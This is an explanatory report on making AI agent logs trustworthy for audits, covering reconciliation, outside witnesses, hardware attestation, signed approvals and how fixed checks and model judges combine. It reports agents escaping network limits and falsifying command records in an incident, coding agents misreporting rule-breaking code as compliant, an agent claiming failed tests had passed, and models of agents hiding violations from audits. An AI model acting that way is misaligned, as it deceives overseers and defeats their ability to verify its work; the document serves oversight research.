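The processor's record exposes the missing refund. With the $80 restored, replay gives the original results again.

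Let L be the set of refunds in the log and P the set in the processor's record. A full reconciliation computes two differences:

- P − L, the refunds that the processor paid but the log omits
- L − P, the refunds in the log that the processor never paid

Every refund in the agent's log should appear in the payment processor's record, and vice versa. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because an omitted refund of $80 and an invented refund of $80 would cancel out. The auditor should get the record directly from the processor, since the shop could edit its own copy. Some differences will be innocent. For example, the processor may date a refund made just before midnight to the following day, so the program needs a rule for timing differences before it reports a missing entry.

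Qu and Chen used this method in a live test with a broker's paper-trading account, which follows real markets without using real money. After each session's orders, their software reconciled the portfolio with the broker's position list and cash ledger, so the agent couldn't start the next session with shares that existed only in its own records.

Matching records is easier if both parties use the same reference number. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal for a task reference that would be attached to every request an agent makes and recorded by each participating company. An auditor could then collect all the entries for one job from the shop, the processor and the delivery company. The reference wouldn't authorize anything by itself, so the proposal links it to a signed record of what the user had approved.

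Reconciliation covers only facts that the other party also recorded. The processor has no record of whether a manager approved the refund on order A, so its records can't expose a forged approval. Other actions may leave no outside record. If an agent reads a confidential file on the shop's own server, the shop's log may be the only evidence.

### Outside witnesses

Another way to expose the deletion is to have an outsider keep a copy of the end marker. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's small open-source package, which records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. Anyone can check the chain without an account or the vendor's permission. But according to the article, a company that holds its own chain can't use it to prove that the log is complete, because it could delete a bad day's records, recompute the hashes and present a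 consistent file.

The remedy is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If a witness stored "3 entries, 834" at 09:45, the shop couldn't later present a log with two entries. The witness needs only those two values, so it never has to see who received a refund. A witness run by the shop would reassure the shop but not its customers. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service, but the deletion example does support the argument.

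The shop could delete an entry added since the witness's last visit without being caught, as long as it does so before the next visit. If the witness last visited at 09:30, it stored "2 entries, 402", which matches the log without the 09:40 refund. More frequent visits shorten the period in which this is possible. For large payments, the shop could require the witness to confirm that it has received the new fingerprint before any money leaves.

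A witness also can't detect events that the recorder skipped. If the refund went out through a program that doesn't write to the log, the witness would store a count of two, but the processor's record would still show the payment. The shop therefore benefits from both methods, because a witness protects internal entries that no other company has, and reconciliation can find payments that never reached the log.

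### Entries that nobody wrote

Sequence numbers can reveal missing log entries, as in Mnemosyne's records, if the numbering software sees every action and nobody can renumber the entries afterwards. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a logging-tool developer's post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, proposes a signed, numbered receipt for every action and a marker at the end.

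Even a log with no false entries can be ambiguous about what it leaves out. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor may be unable to distinguish a phase of work that never took place from one that the system didn't record. They suggest that logs may need explicit entries for the start and end of each phase. For the shop, an entry such as "approval step skipped, amount below $100" would show that no approval existed.

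This is harder when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government publication, explains that the planning and discussion behind a decision may be spread over many agents' records, so that no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. An auditor who receives one agent's complete log may still lack the instruction that caused its action.

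A security incident in July 2026 left an incomplete record. AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kuan told Help Net Security that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days. Reading them all at one per minute would take a person about twelve days without a break. Kuan also said that, according to Hugging Face's write-up, reconstruction by hand is impractical and investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

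When a log is incomplete, whether a verdict is reliable depends on the rule. If the rule forbids access to a certain server, a genuine entry recording such access proves a breach, whatever else is missing. If no entry records it, the auditor can't conclude that the agent obeyed, because the access may be in the missing part. When a rule requires an earlier event, a missing entry can make an agent that obeyed the rule appear to have broken it. If the shop lost its 09:10 approval entry, for example, the program would wrongly report the $120 refund as unapproved. An auditor who knows that a log has gaps should therefore check, for each rule, whether a missing entry could change the verdict, and report "undecidable" if it could.

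### Protecting the recorder with hardware

Hash chains and witnesses protect entries after the recorder has written them, but they don't stop somebody from replacing the recorder with a version that skips certain refunds. Hardware attestation addresses this, typically by having a processor measure the software it loads and sign the measurement with a key protected by the chip. An outside party can then check that the approved version was running.

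Infosecurity Magazine describes TRACE, an open specification for records of this kind. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing software, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would govern the specification. A TRACE record links the following:

- the environment in which the agent ran
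- the software that ran there
- the policies that applied
- the classification of the data
- the tools that the agent used

TRACE uses existing internet standards to define the format of the claims and the roles of the machine that makes them, the party that verifies them and the party that relies on the result. It also uses a draft standard for anchoring records in a public-style ledger, which serves much the same purpose as a witness. An AMD security feature encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud provider's administrators can't access it.

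If the refund shop ran its recorder this way, its staff couldn't secretly swap in a version that ignored refunds above the cap. But a customer would still have to trust the chip maker, the keys in the chip and whoever approved the recorder's code. If the approved code contained a mistake, attestation would only confirm that that code ran. The record would also leave out any payment made outside the protected environment.

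An attested record can show that the software requested a refund, but the payment processor's record is better evidence that the customer got the money. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far, for actions outside the machine, in claiming that TRACE lets people prove what agents actually did. TRACE's software library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use in real audits, especially because many of the downloads may be automated.

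Even with hardware attestation, an audit can still depend on trusting the company being audited. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes a pilot in which the auditing organization AVERI used hardware attestation to test Google's Gemini model on questions that Google couldn't see, without access to the model's weights. The technical report identifies points at which the evaluation still relied on Google.

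### Accurate copies of false statements

A log can be complete and unaltered but still contain false statements. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, the agents couldn't tamper with their logs, but 22% of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of solutions disguised code written for a special case as a general rule. The log preserved the reports and code exactly as the agents wrote them. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the false reports, because it only detects changes to entries after they are logged.

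The shop can reduce this problem by not relying on the agent for facts that other systems know. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an agent collect signed statements from outside services before it takes a high-risk action. For a large refund, the procedure would work like this:

1. The agent declares that it wants to refund $120 on order A. A control program gives the request a random identifier.
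2. The agent asks the approval system for a statement about this request. The system signs the identifier, its own name, the facts and an expiry time together.
3. The control program checks the signature, the identifier and the expiry time, then applies a fixed rule to the facts.
4. If the rule permits the refund, the control program pays it or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It then adds the decision and the signed statement to the log.

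The agent can't forge the approval because it doesn't have the approval system's key. It also can't reuse the statement to approve order B, because that request has a different identifier. If the signed facts include the amount, the fixed rule can catch a swap like the one in Arslan's trial.

Salfeld-Nebgen describes several limits of signed statements. A signature proves that the approval system signed the statement, not that the statement is true. A manager may have clicked "approve" without reading the request, or a thief may have copied the signing key. Facts can also change between the check and the payment. The expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so facts that can change suddenly need a short expiry time or a second check just before the action. Each statement also adds delay and engineering work, which may be reasonable for a controlled drug prescription but excessive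 for an $8 refund. The paper presents a working prototype but no measurements of how many false approvals the method would prevent.

### Agents with a reason to hide evidence

An agent, like the shop, may want to change the record. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from the Hugging Face intrusion. It cites a finding by METR and Redwood, which investigated the intrusion, that some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show different actions from the ones they had taken. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's grader didn't perform one.

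The standard economic account of enforcement says that a rational agent obeys a rule if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it. Let g be the gain, p the chance of an audit and S the penalty. The condition is

p × S > g

With a gain of 10 and audits of 1% of runs, any penalty above 1,000 outweighs the gain on average. Audits can be rare because the developer of an AI agent writes the training objective and can set a much higher penalty than a court, which can't fine a person more than the person owns.

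Concealment changes this. In a simplified version of the problem, let q be the chance that evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempt to hide it. The condition becomes

p × q × S > g

If q is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 2,000, but no penalty is large enough if q is 0, because the auditor finds nothing to punish.

Gans and Holden's main result is that rare audits deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives concealment and agents can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. Deterrence is still possible if agents can erase evidence. The developer can reduce what agents gain from breaking the rules, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task can't be completed legitimately. Making concealment harder, or removing some ways to do it, also helps.

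The model also predicts that when auditing is stronger, the agents that still commit violations hide them better. A company that doubles its audits and finds fewer violations can't be sure that fewer took place. These results are theoretical. As Market Business News notes in its summary, the paper doesn't test the controls in a working company, and real agents may not respond to incentives as the model assumes.

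*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of the same incident. The more credible a check is, the more reason agents have to attack the evidence behind it. If OpenAI had performed the check that the agents expected, but on a record within their reach, the agents could have defeated it by altering the record. A developer should therefore move the log out of the agents' reach before telling them about an audit.

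### A model judge with the same log

Using a model judge instead of recomputing the state wouldn't reveal the deleted refund. The shortened log agrees with the agent's report, so even a very capable judge would find no sign of the missing $80 in it.

A judge may notice a deleted payment that a program reading only payment entries would miss. For example, a customer's message in the log might thank the shop for "both refunds" when the entries show only one. An editor who knows this can delete the message too. If the processor's record is available, either a judge or a few lines of code could find the missing payment.

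*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a scale for the independence of an audit and applies it to an imagined purchasing agent. In one case, an internal audit team has a second agent repeat the first agent's work from the provider's logs. Both agents use the same model family and software connections. The paper gives this audit grade 0, the same as a report the first agent writes about itself. The evidence is stronger in another case, where hardware protects the agent, its tool calls are signed and an outside witness keeps track of the log. The grades come from analysis of a hypothetical case, so they don't measure how many faults each audit would find.

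### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions, but a shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

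The article doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or an outside witness. Futurium's contributor acknowledges that the article reads like a rule about storage, but argues that records are useful in a dispute only if an outsider can verify them without trusting the company. This is a reasonable argument for better logs, but the contributor develops a tool for making them, and the argument isn't an official interpretation of the law. A company could meet a basic duty to keep logs and still be unable to prove that the $80 refund never existed.

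### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough for an audit may contain customers' names, complaints and payment details. Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values. Its redaction matches common patterns of secrets and personal data, so it could miss a private detail in an unusual form.

Hashing doesn't hide a value if it has few possible values. Refunds between one cent and $500 have only 50,000 possible amounts, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to find the match. Adding a long random string to each amount before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

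Redaction also makes recomputation harder. A program can't add up refunds if the log contains only hashes of their amounts, so the shop needs to keep the amounts readable for rule 2. It could replace each customer's name with a fixed random code, which would still let the program total each customer's refunds but would reveal that the same person made several purchases. Fortune raises the same concern about a task reference shared by several companies, since even a random identifier can link a person's activity across services.

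A customer may also ask the shop to erase personal data, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only a protected hash of them in the log. It can then delete the file without affecting the chain, but an auditor can no longer replay any rule that needs the deleted details.

Tamper protection requires little storage or time. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so fingerprints for a million entries need 32 megabytes. In an experiment by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. At that rate, 100 actions would take less than a second longer.

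The contents take up much more space, especially if the recorder saves every model request in full. If a run makes 100 model calls and each sends 400 kilobytes of text, the requests alone take up 40 megabytes, or 400 gigabytes for 10,000 runs. Each request usually contains most of the previous one, so storing repeated text only once would save a lot of space.

Reading a large log with models can cost more than storing it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 running models for their analysis. A program could have counted payments or checked the order of commands for far less, but much of the investigation concerned the agents' reasoning, which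 fixed rules can't interpret.

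## How can fixed checks and model judges be combined?

An auditor with a mixed set of rules, like the refund shop's, needs both methods. Developers have combined them in several ways, which differ in what the model does and therefore in where mistakes can occur.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What code does | Where mistakes enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks first, judge for the rest | Answers questions that code can't settle | Applies fixed rules to every run | A wrong rule, a question sent to the wrong checker, a wrong judgment |
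| Model extracts, code decides | Turns text into facts, such as a date or a yes | Applies the rule to those facts | A misread text, a formula that doesn't match the rule |
| Agent cites, code recomputes | Submits claims with references to log entries | Recalculates each claim from the entries | An incomplete list of required claims, selective references |

All three arrangements also depend on a log that the agent can't alter.

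### Fixed checks on every run and a judge for the rest

In the refund shop, a program would apply rules 1 and 2 to every refund, and a model judge would consider only rule 3. The program should also pass its results to the judge, including the $200 the customer received, so that the judge doesn't have to add up the payments itself. Exceeding the cap should still count as a breach even if the judge approves of everything else. The shop still has to divide the rules correctly between code and judge, which is the problem Rhodes's COVER procedure addresses.

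In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) apply the same order of work inside an agent's own software. They examine each point where information moves, such as from a web page into the model's prompt, and conclude that code can check most of these points without a model. For example, code can confirm that nobody has changed a rules file, or that a helper agent has no more permissions than the agent that assigned its task.

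Other points need a model as well. When a conversation gets too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which can drop constraints the user set. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Code can search a summary for an order number, but it can't easily recognize a paraphrased constraint. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that a model check whether each constraint survives in the summary, and that a fixed rule block or repair the summary if any are missing.

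*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed checks alongside model judges. Its benchmark for coding agents has 16 scenarios, each with a relaxed and an impatient simulated user, so each agent completes 32 runs. Code runs tests, looks for forbidden file changes and searches for expected text. Model judges then score five things: the final result, instruction following, avoidable failures, tool use, and how pleasant the agent was to work with. Each score comes with a written review that cites specific places in the run.

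The reviews are useful when a check passes but the work is poor. For example, one of the benchmark's checks looks only for a new file with a suitable name. Documentation for functions that the project doesn't have would pass this check, but a judge that read the code could notice the mistake. Podivilov and colleagues also mention agents that pass by taking fragile shortcuts, skip validation they were told to do, or misreport the final state.

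According to the reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the agent claimed in some runs that all tests had passed although the log recorded failures in the project's build checks. A fixed check could have found this by comparing the claimed test results with the recorded ones, but only if somebody had thought to make that comparison. Developers can use a judge's reviews to find faults that deserve their own fixed check.

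AgentLens also computes a quality index, the unweighted average of the five judge scores and the fixed-check score. An agent that scored 90 on all five judge scores and 0 on the fixed checks would get 75. Anyone choosing an agent should therefore look at the separate scores, which the benchmark also reports. The accuracy of the judge scores is uncertain because the team has done only small, informal comparisons with human reviewers.

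### A model extracts the facts and code applies the rule

Many rules are exact but depend on facts that appear only in text. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, describe a system that uses models to find the facts and a proof tool to apply the rules. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay that starts on March 15. FormalJudge checks the run in four steps:

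1. A model breaks the request into small questions, such as whether the agent booked a flight and when it arrives.
2. Code reads the answers from structured fields where it can. A model answers the remaining questions and sees only the part of the record relevant to each one.
3. A model writes the user's conditions as formulas in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that code meets its specification.
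4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, determines whether the facts satisfy them.

The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day before the traveler arrives, so the run fails. A model judge that read the whole record at once might have missed the one-day mismatch.

The example also contains a mistake that the proof tool can't detect. The printed formula requires the check-in date to be on or after the arrival date. It correctly rejects March 15, but it would accept March 18, although the user wanted the hotel from the day of arrival. Z3 would evaluate this formula correctly every time. Zhou and colleagues say that most of FormalJudge's remaining errors occur when models break down the request or extract facts from the record.

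The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.5 to check runs by seven agents on three benchmarks. Averaged over the agents, the methods agreed with the reference labels at these rates:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Harmful actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Users' constraints on orders and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
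| Deceivers | Agents that hide a failure | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge did better than the plain judge for every agent on every benchmark. The abstract gives the average improvement as 16.6%, while the average calculated from the results table is 17.7 percentage points.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks because models supplied many of the reference labels. The main text describes a vote among three models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but according to an appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the VitaBench runs alone. If Claude made a mistake as the labeler and repeated it as the checker, the mistake would count as a correct verdict. The plain judge had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain FormalJudge's lead, but it means the table shows agreement with models more than it shows accuracy.

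The labels for Deceivers have a different problem. In this benchmark, some agents had broken tools, and Zhou and colleagues expected a run to be deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas for the benchmark is

tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬ disclosed → deceptive

This formula is almost the definition of the label. In one of the paper's cases, an agent couldn't open a PDF but wrote a confident memo about its contents. The formula gives the right verdict, while the plain judge called the agent honest. But much of the 28-point gain may come from giving FormalJudge a rule that the plain judge had to infer. The formula would also flag an agent that met an error, retried successfully and saw no reason to mention it. The benchmark rarely tests that case because the tools worked in its honest runs.

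For one finished run, FormalJudge's small, separate questions seem a more likely cause of its advantage over Python checks than mathematical proof, the explanation Zhou and colleagues give. Once the three facts in the formula are known, Python and Dafny give the same result. The paper describes a comparison that would help settle this, in which a model extracts the facts first and then judges without a proof tool, but the main results table doesn't include it.

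On the same benchmark, FormalJudge detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter model more than 90% of the time, even when it used a 7-billion-parameter model itself. Plain judges did worse as the agents got larger, falling from 78–85% to 62–71%. This is encouraging for using small models to check large ones, since answering simple questions takes less ability than judging a whole run. The result needs repeating on a benchmark whose labels match the checker's formulas less closely.

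An attacker can also target the model that extracts the facts. In Arslan's loan experiment, text in an application caused a model to record €40,000 as €4,000. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's limits from the user's own messages before the agent reads any outside text, so that an injected instruction can't change them. They also recommend storing the checking model's prompt and output, which lets an auditor compare each extracted fact with its source.

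### The agent cites log entries and code recomputes its claims

An agent can submit its results in a form that code can check. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a program that decides whether an agent may declare its job complete. The program uses three documents. A contract, which the agent can't write, lists the required answers and the allowed calculations. A ledger holds a receipt for each tool call, showing the result and whether the call succeeded. A certificate from the agent lists, for each required answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

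Suppose the refund shop requires the total paid to a customer that day. The agent claims $120, cites the 09:12 refund and names "sum" as the calculation. Liu's algorithm would check the certificate as follows:

1. Compare the certificate's fingerprint of the task description with the trusted one.
2. Check that the certificate, contract and ledger are for the same task, and that the certificate contains the current ledger's fingerprint. If the agent prepared its certificate before the 09:40 refund, the fingerprint no longer matches and the certificate fails.
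3. Look for duplicate or conflicting identifiers, missing answers and extra answers that the contract forbids.
4. For each answer, check that every cited receipt exists and that its tool call succeeded and passed validation.
5. Check that the answer cites the right number of receipts, and that they concern the right customer, type of value, level of detail and dates.
6. Check that the contract allows this calculation with these exact settings.
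7. Repeat the calculation and compare the result with the claimed value, within any tolerance that the contract allows.

The program returns "complete" if every check passes. If a check fails or the program itself has an error, it returns "continue" with a reason. The agent can then look for the missing evidence or correct the claim.

The algorithm could still accept a false total. After the 09:40 refund, the agent could write a new certificate with the current fingerprint but again cite only the $120 payment. The sum of that one receipt is $120, so the last step passes. The count in the fifth step would catch the omission only if the contract required two receipts, but the shop can't know in advance how many refunds its agent will pay. For totals, the shop should have code select every matching refund instead of relying on the agent's references.

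Liu first tested the algorithm on 36 invented tasks, such as looking up a value or adding up a column. Each task had one finished version and eight versions with a fault, such as a missing answer, an altered value or a reference to a receipt that didn't exist. The algorithm rejected all 288 faulty versions and accepted all 36 finished ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model judge that read the full record, accepted 56 faulty versions and rejected 18 finished ones. When Liu removed the recalculation step, the algorithm accepted all 36 altered values.

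Liu designed these faults to match the checks, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program works as intended. The next experiment was more demanding because agents kept working after each verdict. They started either with all the evidence they needed or with some of it missing. The main analysis covers 22 new tasks, each run three times from both starting points.

| What decided when to stop | Unsupported stops, evidence missing (of 66) | Finished with support, all runs (of 132) | Refused to stop, evidence complete (of 66) |
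|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's algorithm | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Existing control program | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model judge with the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |

The algorithm prevented unsupported stops without reducing the number of tasks the agents finished. On three types of fault absent from the first experiment, it allowed no unsupported stops in 18 runs, compared with six for the control program. But 35 of its 132 runs never reached a supported answer, because rejecting a claim doesn't find the missing evidence. Even with no unsupported stops observed, the data are consistent with failures on up to 13% of tasks if each of the 22 tasks counts as one independent test. Liu is the only author, and nobody has independently reproduced the results.

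### Binding a sentence to its evidence

Liu's certificates suit values that code can recalculate, but agents also make claims in sentences and cite documents to support them. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an answer's citation and log can both be genuine even though the citation belongs to a different claim or run.

In one study, a receipt records the sentence's exact position in the agent's output, the passage cited, the document version and a hash of all events up to the answer. A second hash covers all these items, so moving a citation to another sentence or run creates a mismatch. The verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When the researchers moved claims, the joint receipt caught 99% of the changes. Separate records of the citation and the log caught only 18%, or 23% with a shared run number.

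A valid receipt shows that the agent wrote a sentence and cited a passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence. Hu and colleagues keep the result of the receipt check separate from the result of the support check. Their simplest support check accepts a claim if the passage contains at least half of the claim's distinct words. It would accept "The manager approved the refund" with the passage "The manager has not approved the refund", since the passage contains every word of the claim. In one experiment, the system rejected all 144 damaged receipts but accepted all 16 claims designed to mislead the word test.

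A better rule, which looks for conflicts between claim and passage, wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separately labeled set, and 9.4% when the faults were of new kinds. A model judge could instead interpret the passage and check the claim against it, while the receipt would guarantee that the judge had the right passage.

### When both checkers miss the same runs

As with two judges, pairing a fixed check with a judge reduces misses only if the two miss different runs. Suppose that 100 runs are bad, the fixed check misses 40 of them, and the judge misses 20. If an auditor flags every run that fails either one, a bad run gets through only when both miss it.

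| How the misses overlap | Share of the check's 40 misses that the judge also misses | Bad runs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 0 |
| They are independent | 20% | 8 |
| All the judge's misses are among the check's | 50% | 20 |

In the last row, the fixed check contributes nothing to detection, because the judge alone would also have let 20 bad runs through. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the general calculation as

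Pr(both miss) = Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

where M₁ means that the first checker misses a bad run, and Pr(M₂ | M₁) is the second checker's miss rate on the runs that the first one missed. With independent misses, this is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 in 100.

How many bad runs an auditor accepts also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. For this, Wang and colleagues use

Pr(false acceptance) = Pr(W) × Pr(V | W)

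where W means that the agent's work is wrong and V means that the auditor accepts it. With two checkers, the auditor accepts a run only if both pass it, so Pr(V | W) is the share of bad runs that both miss. If 10% of all runs are bad, the three rows of the table give 0, 8 and 20 false acceptances per 1,000 runs. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. A checker that accepted everything would be right about 90% of these runs and would still let all 100 bad ones through.

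Mohammadi's refund-desk experiment shows how much the faults missed by rules and by a model judge can overlap. The eight rules missed 100 of the 300 planted faults, and the better judge missed 43. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 14 faults, but both missed 41, all of them invented promises. Adding the rules to that judge would have caught only two more faults, while adding a check aimed at promises would have helped far more.

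Using different kinds of evidence can reduce the overlap, as the payment processor's record did for the deleted refund. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's study of models that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the models involved evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe voting rule blocked 7.4%.

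Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that in 68, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. They estimate that a judge reading the ignored evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs, and tests in 21%. These figures are judgments made by Claude, the model that annotated the runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the extra checks in place.

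### Two checkers also raise more false alarms

Flagging a run when either checker objects also adds the two checkers' false alarms together, apart from any that coincide. Suppose the same 1,000 runs include 900 good ones, and each checker wrongly flags 10% of those. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the auditor gets these results:

| When the auditor flags a run | Bad runs caught (of 100) | Good runs flagged (of 900) | Share of alarms that are real |
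|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed check objects | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| The judge objects | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Either objects | 92 | 171 | 35% |
| Both object | 48 | 9 | 84% |

Flagging a run when either the fixed check or the judge objects catches 12 more bad runs than the judge alone, but it adds 81 false alarms. Reviewing those would take a person 13.5 hours if each took ten minutes. That may be worthwhile for large payments but not for $8 refunds.

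Requiring both the fixed check and the model judge to flag a run leaves few false alarms but misses more than half of the bad runs. It also makes little sense when the two test for different things. The judge's opinion of a complaint has no bearing on whether the refunds exceeded $150, so an exact and well-tested check should be able to flag a run by itself. A judge is more useful alongside a rough rule, such as the approval rules that flagged 29% of honest runs in the AgentDojo recordings. It could review those alarms before they reached a person, although it would also wrongly dismiss some real ones.

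### What rules and judges cost

Fixed checks take little time to run. Hu and colleagues verified the receipts from one run in 0.47 milliseconds and reloaded and rechecked the stored record in 1.31 milliseconds. Running the agent again took 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long as the recheck.

Requiring evidence can still make the agent's own work more expensive. In Liu's second experiment, agents under the algorithm used 4,653 more tokens per run than agents under the existing control program, took 2.3 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0025, or about $2,460 per million runs. They also took nearly one more turn on average, since an agent has to resume work when its certificate is rejected.

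Systems that use models to extract facts can cost more than a plain judge, which needs only one model call per run. FormalJudge has 15 questions for each Deceivers run and needs a model call for every question that code can't answer. The panel that supplied reference labels made nine calls per run, which Zhou and colleagues considered too expensive for regular use.

None of these studies measures the cost of writing rules and keeping them up to date. Wang and colleagues list writing policies as a cost of fixed checks but give no figure. The benchmark repairs give some idea of the work involved. Wei and colleagues found verifier errors in 76 of 450 practice runs, and Sierra was still correcting τ-bench tasks 21 months after their release. Log formats need maintenance too, because a renamed field or a new tool can break a rule.

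A simple calculation shows when a rule pays for itself. Let F be the cost of writing and maintaining it, j the cost of judging one run and c the cost of checking one run with code. The rule saves money after

N = F ÷ (j − c)

runs. If the rule costs $2,000, a judge costs two cents per run and code costs almost nothing, N is about 100,000. At 300 refunds a day, the shop would need 11 months to recover the cost. The calculation applies only if the rule replaces a model call. If the judge has to read every case for rule 3 anyway, checking the daily cap with code saves almost nothing, and the reason to do it is accuracy.

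Judges also need maintenance. Li found that a judge's error rates can change with each new version of the agent. Sadhuka and colleagues' method needs 59 labeled successful runs for a 5% false-alarm limit. At ten minutes per run, labeling them would take almost ten hours, and the developer would have to repeat the work whenever the agent changed enough to make the old labels unreliable. A rule such as the $150 cap stays valid when the shop replaces the agent's model, as long as the log keeps the same fields.
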